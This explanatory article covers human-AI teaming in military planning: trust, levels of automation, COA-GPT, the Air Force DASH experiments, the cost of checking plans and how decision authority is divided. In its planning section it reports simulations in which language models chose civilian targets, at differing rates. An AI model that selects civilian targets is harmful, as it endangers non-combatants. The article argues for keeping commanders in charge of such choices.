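# Human-AI teaming in mission planning and small military unit tasks

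## What human-AI teaming means in planning and small units

Human-AI teaming means people and AI systems working toward a shared goal in connected roles, so that the success of each depends on what the others do. Armed forces study it in two main settings. In a headquarters, AI helps with mission planning, which means turning a commander's aim into a plan of tasks, routes, timings and resources, and revising it as events unfold. In the field, robots and drones work beside vehicle crews, aircrews and small infantry units.

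In July 2026 the US Army Research Laboratory took an experimental planning system, COA-GPT, to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California. COA stands for "course of action", a candidate plan for achieving the commander's aim. The system generates these plans, and officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. A planner who uses it starts with several finished plans she didn't write and has to work out which would work in practice. The military's own account, DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, describes cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, but it reports no measurements of speed or plan quality.

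At the African Lion exercise in southern Morocco, a robot with a machine gun on its roof drove across the desert while American soldiers practised conventional tactics nearby, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). An infantry squad, a small unit of roughly nine to thirteen soldiers depending on the force, might have to work with such a vehicle, as in the US Army's Autonomous Squad Member project. The soldiers would need to know where the robot is heading, what will make it stop, and who may order it to fire.

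The planning software and the robot are both agents. An agent is software, or a robot run by software, that chooses or recommends actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. An autonomous teammate is an agent with its own role in a team, where its work and the humans' work depend on each other. Someone still has to decide which plan goes ahead and whether the gun fires. Decision authority is the right to choose, approve, veto or carry out an action, and the responsibility that goes with it. A soldier in Morocco told CBS News, "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer."

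An agent's level of automation is how much it does before a human must act. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a widely used ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At step 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at step 10 it acts and ignores the human. Software that lays out several courses of action for comparison is near the bottom of the scale. A robot may operate at different steps for different jobs, such as step 7 for steering around a rock and step 5 for opening fire.

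### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust, reliance and reliability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Trust is a person's attitude that the agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output, whether they accept, check, change or reject it. Reliability is how often the agent is right in a given kind of situation.

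An agent's reliability, a planner's trust in it and her reliance on it can change in different directions. Suppose an agent recommends river crossings for a supply convoy, and 95 of every 100 recommendations are sound in dry weather but only 60 after heavy rain. On a dry Monday, the planner distrusts the agent because it sent a truck into mud the week before, but she accepts every crossing unchecked because the order is due in an hour and she has four other tasks. Monday goes well, so she trusts the agent more on Tuesday. Heavy rain has now made it less reliable, and she confirms every crossing by drone because her commander has told her to. A researcher who recorded only whether she checked the recommendations would wrongly infer that she trusted the agent on Monday and lost trust in it on Tuesday.

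There is some evidence for Monday's pattern. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy workload led people to use automation they did not trust.

Calibrated trust varies with the agent's reliability in the situation at hand, so in this example it would have been higher on Monday than on Tuesday. Complacency is accepting an agent's output without the checking that the situation calls for. Even on Monday, accepting the output unchecked may have been complacent, if a one-in-twenty chance of losing a truck justified a check. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review that the National Academies wrote for the US Air Force, reports that people who oversee a decision aid tend to adopt its errors. A human check is therefore not an independent second opinion.

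The planner's crowded hour is an example of high workload, the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can handle. Researchers commonly measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Automation can shift workload as well as reduce it. The National Academies committee describes a long-known problem in which people overseeing automation grow bored or turn to other jobs while it works, then have to take on its work all at once when it fails. By then they may also have lost situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Designers try to prevent this through agent transparency, the extent to which an agent shows its aims, reasons, predictions and uncertainty to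 the people who work with it. For the river crossings, a transparent display would have marked which recommendations were based on dry-weather data.

### Tool or teammate

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the chapter on teams in the National Academies review, defines a team by its members' interdependence rather than by whether they are human. A gun, a helmet and a map improve an infantry soldier's performance, but they are not members of the squad because they have no capabilities that interlock with the soldier's and do not share an understanding of the task. The committee also excludes groups of people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders, because they are not interdependent.

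*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows four levels of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member contributes without interacting with the rest. In sequential work, one member must finish before another can begin. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and intensive work involves everyone at once. A planner who asks the software for three courses of action and picks one is working sequentially. If she redraws a route, the software recalculates the fuel, and she moves the start time in response, the work is reciprocal.

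A teammate also differs from a tool in role and initiative. It has a continuing part of the job that the others count on it to do, and it can start some of that work without a prompt. The National Academies committee requires a degree of autonomy as well as interdependence, and specifies autonomy by asking "from whom" and "to do what". Planning software that only answers requests is therefore close to a tool. It would be closer to a teammate if its standing task were to watch the bridges in the chosen plan, warn the planner when one was down and propose another route.

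Researchers do not apply these criteria evenly. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers and found five different kinds of team, from an AI assistant to a group whose members work on a roughly equal footing. In one paper, a single person worked with face-recognition software that controls entry to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew reconnaissance missions together. Both papers called the arrangement a human-AI team. A result about trust from the first study may have little bearing on coordination in the second, so readers need to know what a team did before applying a finding to a squad or planning cell. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, is among the sources with stricter definitions, and it defines teaming as the closest form of collaboration plus social bonding. A robot that carries ammunition would be unlikely to meet that definition.

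There is a serious case against calling any machine a teammate. A soldier who makes a mistake may be court-martialed or killed, while an agent has nothing comparable at stake and cannot answer for what it did. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the National Academies chapter reports, fears that the word will lead users to expect a companion that designers cannot deliver. He prefers names such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make clear that the machine serves human goals under human control. In a book excerpt published as *Hitting the Books*, he adds that engineers who imitate a human colleague may neglect what computers do unusually well, such as searching huge databases or reading sensors that exceed human senses.

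Experiments partly support the worry about trust. Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had 778 people work online with a commercial large language model (software trained to produce text), which they presented to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. Those told it was a teammate trusted it significantly more. The label carried no information about the model's reliability, so it gave them no basis for judging how much to trust it, though it may have happened to correct excessive suspicion. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found mixed effects among 505 students who read a short scenario about an AI joining their team. The word "teammate" led them to attribute more of a mind to the AI, which was associated with greater acceptance. When the analysis controlled for that impression, however, the word lowered their ratings of the AI's usefulness and their intention to work with it. Unlike these students,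 soldiers with weeks of practice on a system have much better evidence about it than its label.

Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) said that when a language model began to feel like a collaborator, it became unclear who owned the outcome. But in the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), with 1,801 participants, people who judged a harmful mistake assigned more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to a human paired with another human, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. The two results are compatible. A planning officer working with an AI may be unsure who owns a decision, while observers hold the officer more responsible if it causes harm. This is a reason to settle who has decision authority before the work starts.

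The National Academies committee replied to Shneiderman that team members need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. Armed forces, for example, have long worked with animals. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, searchers coordinated people, dogs and drones without needing the dogs to search as people would. The committee conceded that current systems fell well short of being effective teammates. Its main, practical argument was that as a machine becomes more capable, more of the humans' work depends on it, and the need for coordination grows. Following earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) restates that this coordination requires people to be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and steer it.

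That reply is sound on methods. A squad has to predict its robot's next move whatever the robot is called, and research on human teams is the obvious place to learn how. The reply does not show that soldiers should be told the robot is a "teammate", and the experiments on labels suggest some caution about using the word. An engineer can use team methods to design a robot that is still issued as equipment. Specialists are still debating the question, as in the essay collection *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), while some practitioners have set it aside. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a "sidekick", which both does work and helps others do theirs, and describes its use in fields including missile defence.

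### The National Academies' account of the problem

The Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned the 2022 National Academies review because it doubted that existing research could support the design of systems for people and AI to work together. The review focused on multi-domain operations, which combine actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Commanders in these operations face more data than their staff can read and have less time to act on it. AI might sift the data and automate part of the planning, but the review committee considered it brittle outside the conditions it was trained for, prone to hidden bias and unable to understand cause and effect. An enemy could exploit each of these weaknesses. The committee therefore expected that people would have to handle novel situations for the foreseeable future, even as automation eroded the awareness and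 manual skill they would need to do so.

Part of this diagnosis is out of date. The committee listed natural language among the things AI still handled unreliably, but by 2026 officers at African Lion were using a large language model to query battlefield data in plain English. This does not show that such models can cope with situations unlike any in their training, which was the committee's larger concern.

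The gaps it identified are in how researchers study teams, and these have dated less. Researchers tested the AI's performance by itself and neglected how a team adapts over shifts, missions and software updates. Their measures of team performance left out the consequences of delay and error in real operations. They did not evaluate whether the AI supported and coordinated with its teammates. Existing models described teams in words but did not predict how one design would perform compared with another.

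Two of the measures the National Academies committee proposed are concrete enough to apply. The time to resolve uncertainty is how long an agent takes to work out what is happening, what its role is, or what the revised plan requires of it. The committee wanted the ratio of that time to the time available to stay far below 1. If a planner has five minutes to make a decision and an agent takes four of them to establish whether a bridge is intact, the ratio is 0.8 and she has one minute left to decide. The over-promise rate is the share of relevant situations in which an agent falls short of what its users had reason to expect. If a route planner advertised as working in all weather fails in 12 of 60 situations, its rate is 0.2. Suppose ten of the 60 situations involved flooded ground and it failed in all ten. If its makers then stop offering it for flooded ground, the rate drops to 2 in 50,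 or 0.04, with no change in the software. The measure rewards honest claims, as the committee intended, but an agent that promises very little may also have a low rate.

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies published from 2015 to 2025. They found that research had moved towards applied, higher-stakes settings since 2020, but they still called for studies that follow teams over time and where they actually work.

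### Four kinds of evidence

Laboratory simulations supply most of the controlled findings. In a 2022 experiment, Rebensky and colleagues had volunteers, 24 years old on average, oversee four simulated drones and identify targets. Each person worked at four levels of automation, in varying order, so that differences between the levels could not come from differences between the people. The great strength of such experiments is that they can show cause and effect. But more than half of the participants had never operated a drone, and their mistakes put no one's life at risk. The researchers also dropped six of the 49 people who finished because their trust or distrust scores lay far from the average, so the study provides little evidence about unusually trusting or suspicious operators.

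In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human plays the agent, usually from a script. This lets researchers learn how people would treat a capability that no software yet has, and stage a failure at a chosen moment, but it does not show whether real software would deliver that capability. The hidden human also understands half-finished sentences and makes human mistakes, so participants may adapt to a partner quite unlike the eventual machine. Language models have made the pretence less necessary for conversation, and participants in the study by Flathmann and colleagues used a real language model.

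Exercises with serving personnel include conditions that laboratories leave out, such as terrain, rank, fatigue and equipment from several suppliers. They can show that a system is usable and where it gets in the way, but they seldom isolate a cause. At the African Lion exercise, an Army officer told CBS News that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The estimate of two or three hours was from memory, and no second staff worked on the same problem without the AI. Contractors seeking orders were also present, and preparation can make a product look better than it is. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that in the US Air Force's planning trials at Nellis, the vendor of the best-scoring tool had cleaned the data before the software received the problem.

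Operational reports describe what happened when forces used an agent on a real mission. They are the only evidence that involves a real enemy and real consequences, and they can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to stage. Readers can rarely calculate a failure rate from them, because that also requires a count of the uneventful missions, and forces choose what to release. The officer in Morocco said that weapons able to fire without a human decision already exist, but declined to say which real operations, if any, had used them.

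## Choosing which planning work to give to the AI

Planning a mission takes several kinds of work, and software that does one well may do another badly. A simple breakdown has seven steps. The staff works out what the commander wants and what the situation requires, generates several courses of action, compares them, and checks that they are feasible. The commander chooses one. The staff then writes orders telling each unit what to do, and replans when events disrupt the plan.

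Published tests concentrate on generating courses of action. The US Army built COA-GPT for this step, and the US Air Force tested AI on the same step in a series of experiments in 2025. A detailed test has also measured how well language models understand the aim, and one brigade staff has described using AI to write its orders. Evidence on the other steps is thinner. Some of the Air Force's tools ranked options, but the published results don't show how often the top-ranked option was the best one. The Air Force itself judged whether the plans were feasible, and people made the final choice. Developers often promise fast replanning during an operation but have published hardly any measurements of it.

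### Understanding the aim and writing the orders

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads all the available material and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs across ten such crises, and the best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58% when the answer appeared in a single document, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer something that no document stated. The models were especially poor at identifying what the commander still needed to find out.

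Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer reading that brief would see nothing wrong with it. To find the omission, she would have to go back to the documents, which is much of the work the software was meant to save her.

There is no human score to compare with the 62%, because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief and the researchers did not commission any. Another language model graded the briefs. In a trial, it agreed only moderately with four trained planners, about as well as they agreed with one another. A staff would want to check for content filtering before a real crisis, because in the test a filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four of its five briefs for another.

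Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried AI on several planning steps during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Writing for the Modern War Institute, they report that one tool extracted tasks, restrictions and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a first warning order within an hour. Later, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes. Another tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's standard format half an hour later. The brigade's executive officer also used AI to generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

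The staff produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers consider faster than most brigades manage. But no second staff did the same work without AI for comparison, and the officers were assessing their own methods. Their list of errors is more useful. The tools got unit names wrong, reversed phase lines (map lines that mark stages of an advance), invented control measures and gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated every output as unchecked.

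The planner, the commander and the operations officer worked out courses of action without AI, because the officers believe this step requires tactical imagination and a sense of what risk the commander will accept. COA-GPT's developers took the opposite view and gave the step to a language model.

### How COA-GPT produces a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built their planner on GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model, without retraining it. They put everything specific to the job in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. There they instructed the model to act as a commander's assistant and gave it only a few sentences of military doctrine, which named the standard forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks.

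The prompt then set out the mission, which was for friendly forces to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. It described the map mostly in words and numbers, including a river running north to south and four named bridges with their coordinates. A list gave the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. A second version of the system also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

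From this the model wrote a plan in a fixed format, with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. A unit could move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Ordinary software drew the commands as arrows on a map. A person could then type a correction, such as "both aviation units should attack the enemy's aircraft", and the model would revise the plan. Once the person approved a plan, the system ran it through a simulated battle and reported the score and the losses.

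The model also had to generate an explanation of why its plan was feasible, but nothing tested that explanation until the simulated battle, after a human had approved the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich ran the simulation in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft II. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each unit it lost. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned by trial and error, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's.

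That is a good result for a plan written in seconds, but it is limited evidence about planning because the human expert played the game live instead of writing a plan. The expert steered units throughout, while COA-GPT's units kept their first command until the battle ended. The researchers suggest that these fixed commands are why COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the methods they compared it with. The fixed commands also mean that they did not test replanning during a battle. The enemy was simple, with ground forces in fixed defensive positions and one aviation unit flying a set patrol.

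The sample was also effectively smaller than the 50 runs for each version of the system, because those runs came from five plans simulated ten times each in a game with little randomness. The feedback was always the same two prewritten instructions, and the second specified how to divide the force and what to attack. Some of the improvement therefore came from a human's tactics, which the model only had to follow.

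By the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, the Army was using COA-GPT to study how soldiers and AI plan together. Researchers can now swap its components, according to DVIDS, so the 2024 scores may not describe the current system. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, said it is difficult to convey intent clearly to machines when the staff is spread across several places, a problem the simulation had not tested. The team's solution so far is the shared map. The laboratory has yet to study how the software changes planning staff's jobs and which skills planners will need. There is still no public evidence that soldiers produce better plans with COA-GPT than without it.

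### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week events in Las Vegas where software teams from industry and the military build planning tools. Serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try the tools in simulated conflicts.

The first sprint took place in April 2025 with US and Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Participants responded to problems ranging from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft. The Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster and let the staff deal with twice as many problems and find three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human error. But according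 to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the staff first worked without AI and then used it on a similar scenario, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

DASH-2, in July 2025, gave the tools a narrower task, which was to rank the weapon systems best able to destroy a given target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the programme, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The outlet calculated this as a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave a figure of sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air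 Force DASH wargame* (2025). Dividing 16 minutes by eight seconds gives 120. None of the three figures includes the time a person needs to check the tools' recommendations.

Officials also gave differing accounts of the plans' quality. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described subtle mistakes, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

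Both descriptions can be true. If people and software each get 30% of their plans wrong, a reviewer has about one flawed plan to find among three human plans, but three among ten machine plans. The 30% is realistic for at least one of the tools, since about 70% of its recommendations were valid. Officials said that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that share above 90%, but this is a projection, not a test result.

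In DASH-3, in September 2025, US, Canadian and British personnel had to produce complete courses of action for carrying out an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to the official account on DVIDS, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

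Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for the real figures that battle managers know. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The 48% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced crew would do on a familiar problem.

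The winning vendor's data cleaning included standardising the figures, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material into a form the software could use. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed. The reported planning time of under a minute does not appear to include it.

The comparison was also between the best of several tools and people in general, and picking the highest score overstates how good that tool is. If seven equally good tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and each submitted 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93% by luck alone. Luck of that size could not explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but it could make the best tool's score higher than it would be on its next 30 plans. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would have been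 fairer.

Weather was largely missing from DASH-3 because the simulation could not represent it fully. People simulated its effects by hand, announcing a closed airfield or a delay. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 had concerned sensors and weather, so DASH-3 was a weak test of whether developers had fixed that kind of mistake. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and generating courses of action is only one of them.

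*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a larger event called MASH, where the Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026. One tool recommended options for dealing with a target, a second ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other help the plan would need. Different companies built the three tools, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's software passed data between them.

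Errors accumulate when steps are connected. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, the chain is right about 91% of the time. With 13 such steps, it is right 67% of the time. The validity of the finished plan is therefore the most important result, and the Air Force has not published it for MASH. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, told Henley that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could complete five or six with the tool, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

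Another sprint in July 2026 again used tools for recommending actions and generating courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, because experts may disagree about which plans are valid. Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) reports that researchers collected workload data but gives no figures, and Henley gives none for speed or validity.

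### The cost of checking

The DASH-2 figures show how checking can reduce the time saved by fast planning. If a reviewer needs two minutes per plan, checking the software's ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three. The human plans should be checked too, which adds six minutes and brings their total to 22. The software's 120-fold speed advantage then shrinks to a lead of about two minutes, though the commander has ten plans to choose from instead of three.

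When an AI generates hundreds of plans, people cannot check them all. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Reviewing 300 solutions at two minutes each would take ten hours. In practice, people would look only at the top of a ranked list, so which plans the commander saw would depend on the ranking.

Checking also lets some errors through. Suppose that 70% of plans are valid, and that the reviewer approves all of those and catches 80% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 plans, she approves the 70 valid ones. She catches 24 of the 30 flawed plans and approves the other six. Of the 76 plans she has approved, about 8% are still flawed. In general, if *v* is the share of plans that are valid and *c* is the share of flawed plans that she catches, then

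flawed share of approved plans = (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) / [*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*)]

If the reviewer catches only half of the flawed plans, the share of approved plans that are flawed rises from 8% to 18%. A display that makes flaws easier to find would lower that share, but better software would lower it more. If 97% of the plans were valid, as with the best DASH-3 tool, only 0.6% of approved plans would be flawed, or 2.4% with a complacent reviewer who caught one flawed plan in five. If 48% were valid, as with the plans people made in DASH-3, 18% of approved plans would be flawed even with the careful reviewer. If the tool could match its 97% on unprepared data and familiar problems, there would be a strong case for letting software write the first draft.

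A planner who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first one she approves, which under the original assumptions takes an average of 1.3 checks, or less than three minutes. That plan still has an 8% chance of being flawed. If she later discovers the flaw, the remaining plans may not help her. Software that does not account for the effect of cloud on one sensor will probably make the same mistake in all ten plans.

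### When to hand over a step

A planning step is a good candidate for AI when the information it needs is already written down. Matching weapons to targets, for example, depends heavily on ranges, positions and the number of weapons available, which can be listed in a table. Extracting deadlines from a division's order also relies on written information. But the MA-Bench scores suggest that staff should keep working out for themselves what the order implies but does not state, even if they let a model prepare the first list.

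This may partly explain why the Air Force and the brigade at Fort Polk made opposite decisions about generating courses of action. In DASH-3, the software received spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, including their chances of defeating a given target. The brigade's plan depended on how officers read the ground and the enemy. The brigade's officers believe on principle that humans should write the courses of action, but they did not try having AI write them, so their experience cannot show that AI would have written worse plans. A staff could test this with little extra work by having AI draft courses of action after the officers had written their own.

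Staff should also be able to check the output faster than they could produce it themselves, without relying on the software's own explanation. Orders drafted from a transcript are easy to check because the officers who spoke know what they meant. Separate software can recalculate fuel and travel times. A missing threat is much harder to catch because the reviewer may have to repeat the analysis to notice it.

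The staff should test the step under the conditions in which it will be used. They should prepare the data themselves, work on problems they have trained for, and count the time spent preparing and checking. They should record how many flawed plans the software wrote and how many they approved, and compare the results with those of people and software working separately.

The time available to correct a mistake matters too. When section chiefs read a draft order hours before it goes out, they can fix a wrong unit name in a minute. An error in a new route for a convoy that is already moving may go unnoticed until the trucks have turned. Automating replanning therefore requires stronger evidence than automating drafting, even though speed is most valuable in replanning.

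The commander should still choose the plan even if the software becomes very accurate. The choice between a fast plan that endangers a village and a slow one that endangers the soldiers depends on what risk is acceptable, which a validity score cannot determine. Different models would also choose differently. In the simulations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), LLaMA-3.1, an older language model, chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per run, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Ranking plans raises the same problem on a smaller scale, so the commander should set the ranking criteria and be able to see some of the plans the software ranked low.

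Finally, the staff must still be able to do the step without the software. The tools at Fort Polk ran on a good, unclassified network that no enemy was trying to disrupt. The brigade's officers recommend finding out which tools work with a poor connection and rehearsing the planning process without any of them.

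## Dividing decision authority between people and agents

When software takes over a planning step, people must still decide what it may do with its answer. Suppose a supply convoy is on the road when a drone detects that the next bridge is down. The agent could tell the planner and leave her to find another route. It could recommend a route. It could write new orders and send them if she approves. It could tell her that the orders will go to the drivers in 60 seconds unless she vetoes them. Or it could redirect the convoy and report to her afterwards. The last four options match steps 4 to 7 of the ten-step automation scale.

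The biggest change in authority is the move from requiring the planner's approval to giving her only a veto, because it reverses what happens when she does nothing. If she is busy on the radio, an agent that needs her approval keeps the convoy waiting, while an agent that she can only veto sends it down the new road. Neither default is always safer. A convoy halted in the open may be in more danger than one on a poor road, but nobody can undo a shot that a robot fired because an objection came too late.

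An agent can also hold different authority over different parts of one decision. Rebensky and colleagues cite a recommendation from 2000 to automate information gathering and analysis heavily, but high-risk choices and actions less.

### Experiments that varied the agent's role

Rebensky and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of dividing authority between a person and drone software, analysing results from 41 volunteers, mostly novices. In each five-minute mission, four drones flew themselves along separate routes and photographed the soldiers they found. The volunteer was responsible for marking each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The software missed two soldiers in every mission and, when it did the labelling, got two labels wrong. Volunteers knew it was right about nine times in ten.

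In the manual condition, the drones only found the soldiers. In the advice condition, they also suggested a label, which the volunteer still had to enter. In the consent condition, they filled in the label, and the volunteer confirmed or changed it. In the condition the researchers called "veto", the software confirmed its own labels, and the volunteer could correct them later. Because the software did not wait for an objection, in practice it acted and reported, and the experiment did not include a true veto with a time limit.

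| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Wrong convoy routes (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: agent informs | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice: agent recommends | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent: agent acts after approval | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| "Veto": agent acts and reports | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

In the advice condition, where the software suggested labels, accuracy and workload did not change significantly. One volunteer said that having to check every picture still felt like the manual condition. In the consent condition, where the software filled in the label, accuracy rose and workload fell, although the labels were no more reliable. Fewer clicks may explain the improvement, but so may the wording of the messages. The advice message said that the drone "thinks" a soldier is friendly, while the consent message said that it had "marked" him as friendly. The researchers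 suspect that "thinks" invited doubt.

The last two conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy or workload, but people supervised the software less well when it confirmed its own labels, leaving more wrong labels uncorrected and finding fewer of the targets it had missed. By the researchers' count of 26 targets per mission, the software alone would have got 22 right, or 84.6%. If the accuracy score covers all 26, volunteers in the "veto" condition corrected only about one of the software's four errors on average. People who did all the labelling themselves were no more accurate than the software would have been alone.

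The researchers favour consent for identifying targets, and volunteers rated it the most effective arrangement, at 4.1 out of 5. The researchers suggest that advice might suit missile strikes better. They also give some weight to the convoy-route results, where advice and consent produced the fewest mistakes. This evidence is weak because, even if the manual and advice conditions were equally good, four mistakes would all occur in the same condition by chance about one time in eight.

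Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, tested a planning agent with more experienced people, ten military helicopter pilots who averaged almost 2,500 flight hours. The pilots flew simulated transport missions with three drones at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. Ground units asked to borrow the drones, and the pilot had to fit each request into his own plan. Each pilot flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. He handled the requests unaided in two missions, the agent offered him a range of workable solutions without rating them in another two, and it proposed only the solution it rated best in the remaining two. Once in every mission, the simulation froze without warning and the pilot had to mark on a blank map where he thought the drones were.

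Compared with planning unaided, pilots took about 29% less time to handle a request when they had alternatives to choose from, and 34% less with a single proposal. But with the single proposal, their errors in placing the drones were about 25% larger than when they planned unaided. They also drew wider areas of uncertainty around the drones, so they seem to have known that they were losing track of them. The alternatives did not have this effect, but pilots rated their workload highest with them, at 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.05 when planning unaided and 1.8 with the single proposal.

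Roth and Schulte suggest that pilots remember a plan better when they have worked it out themselves. They describe their results as trends that did not reach statistical significance, which is unsurprising with ten pilots. Planning with the agent's help may also have been faster partly because planning unaided required using buttons that were far apart. The pilot made the final decision in all three conditions, so if the trend is real, an agent can weaken a pilot's understanding of the situation even without authority to act.

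The researchers also designed, but had no time to test, a middle option where the agent offers its best solution for each drone. They reasoned that a pilot who rejects a proposal probably dislikes something specific about it, and a near-identical alternative would have the same fault. Three plans that each use a different drone would give the pilot a more useful choice.

### Fixed and changing authority

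A unit can fix how people and agents share authority over each decision before a mission, or let either a person or the agent change this during the mission. Fixed authority is the easiest to train for, and everyone knows who decides. But an approval rule that works on a quiet road may leave a robot standing still under fire. With human-adjusted authority, an operator can give the agent more freedom before a busy period and take it back afterwards. However, she has to remember to do both, and she has the least attention to spare for this when she needs help. Agent-adjusted authority removes that task, and some systems base the change on an estimate of her workload. But she may not realise which decisions she still has to make.

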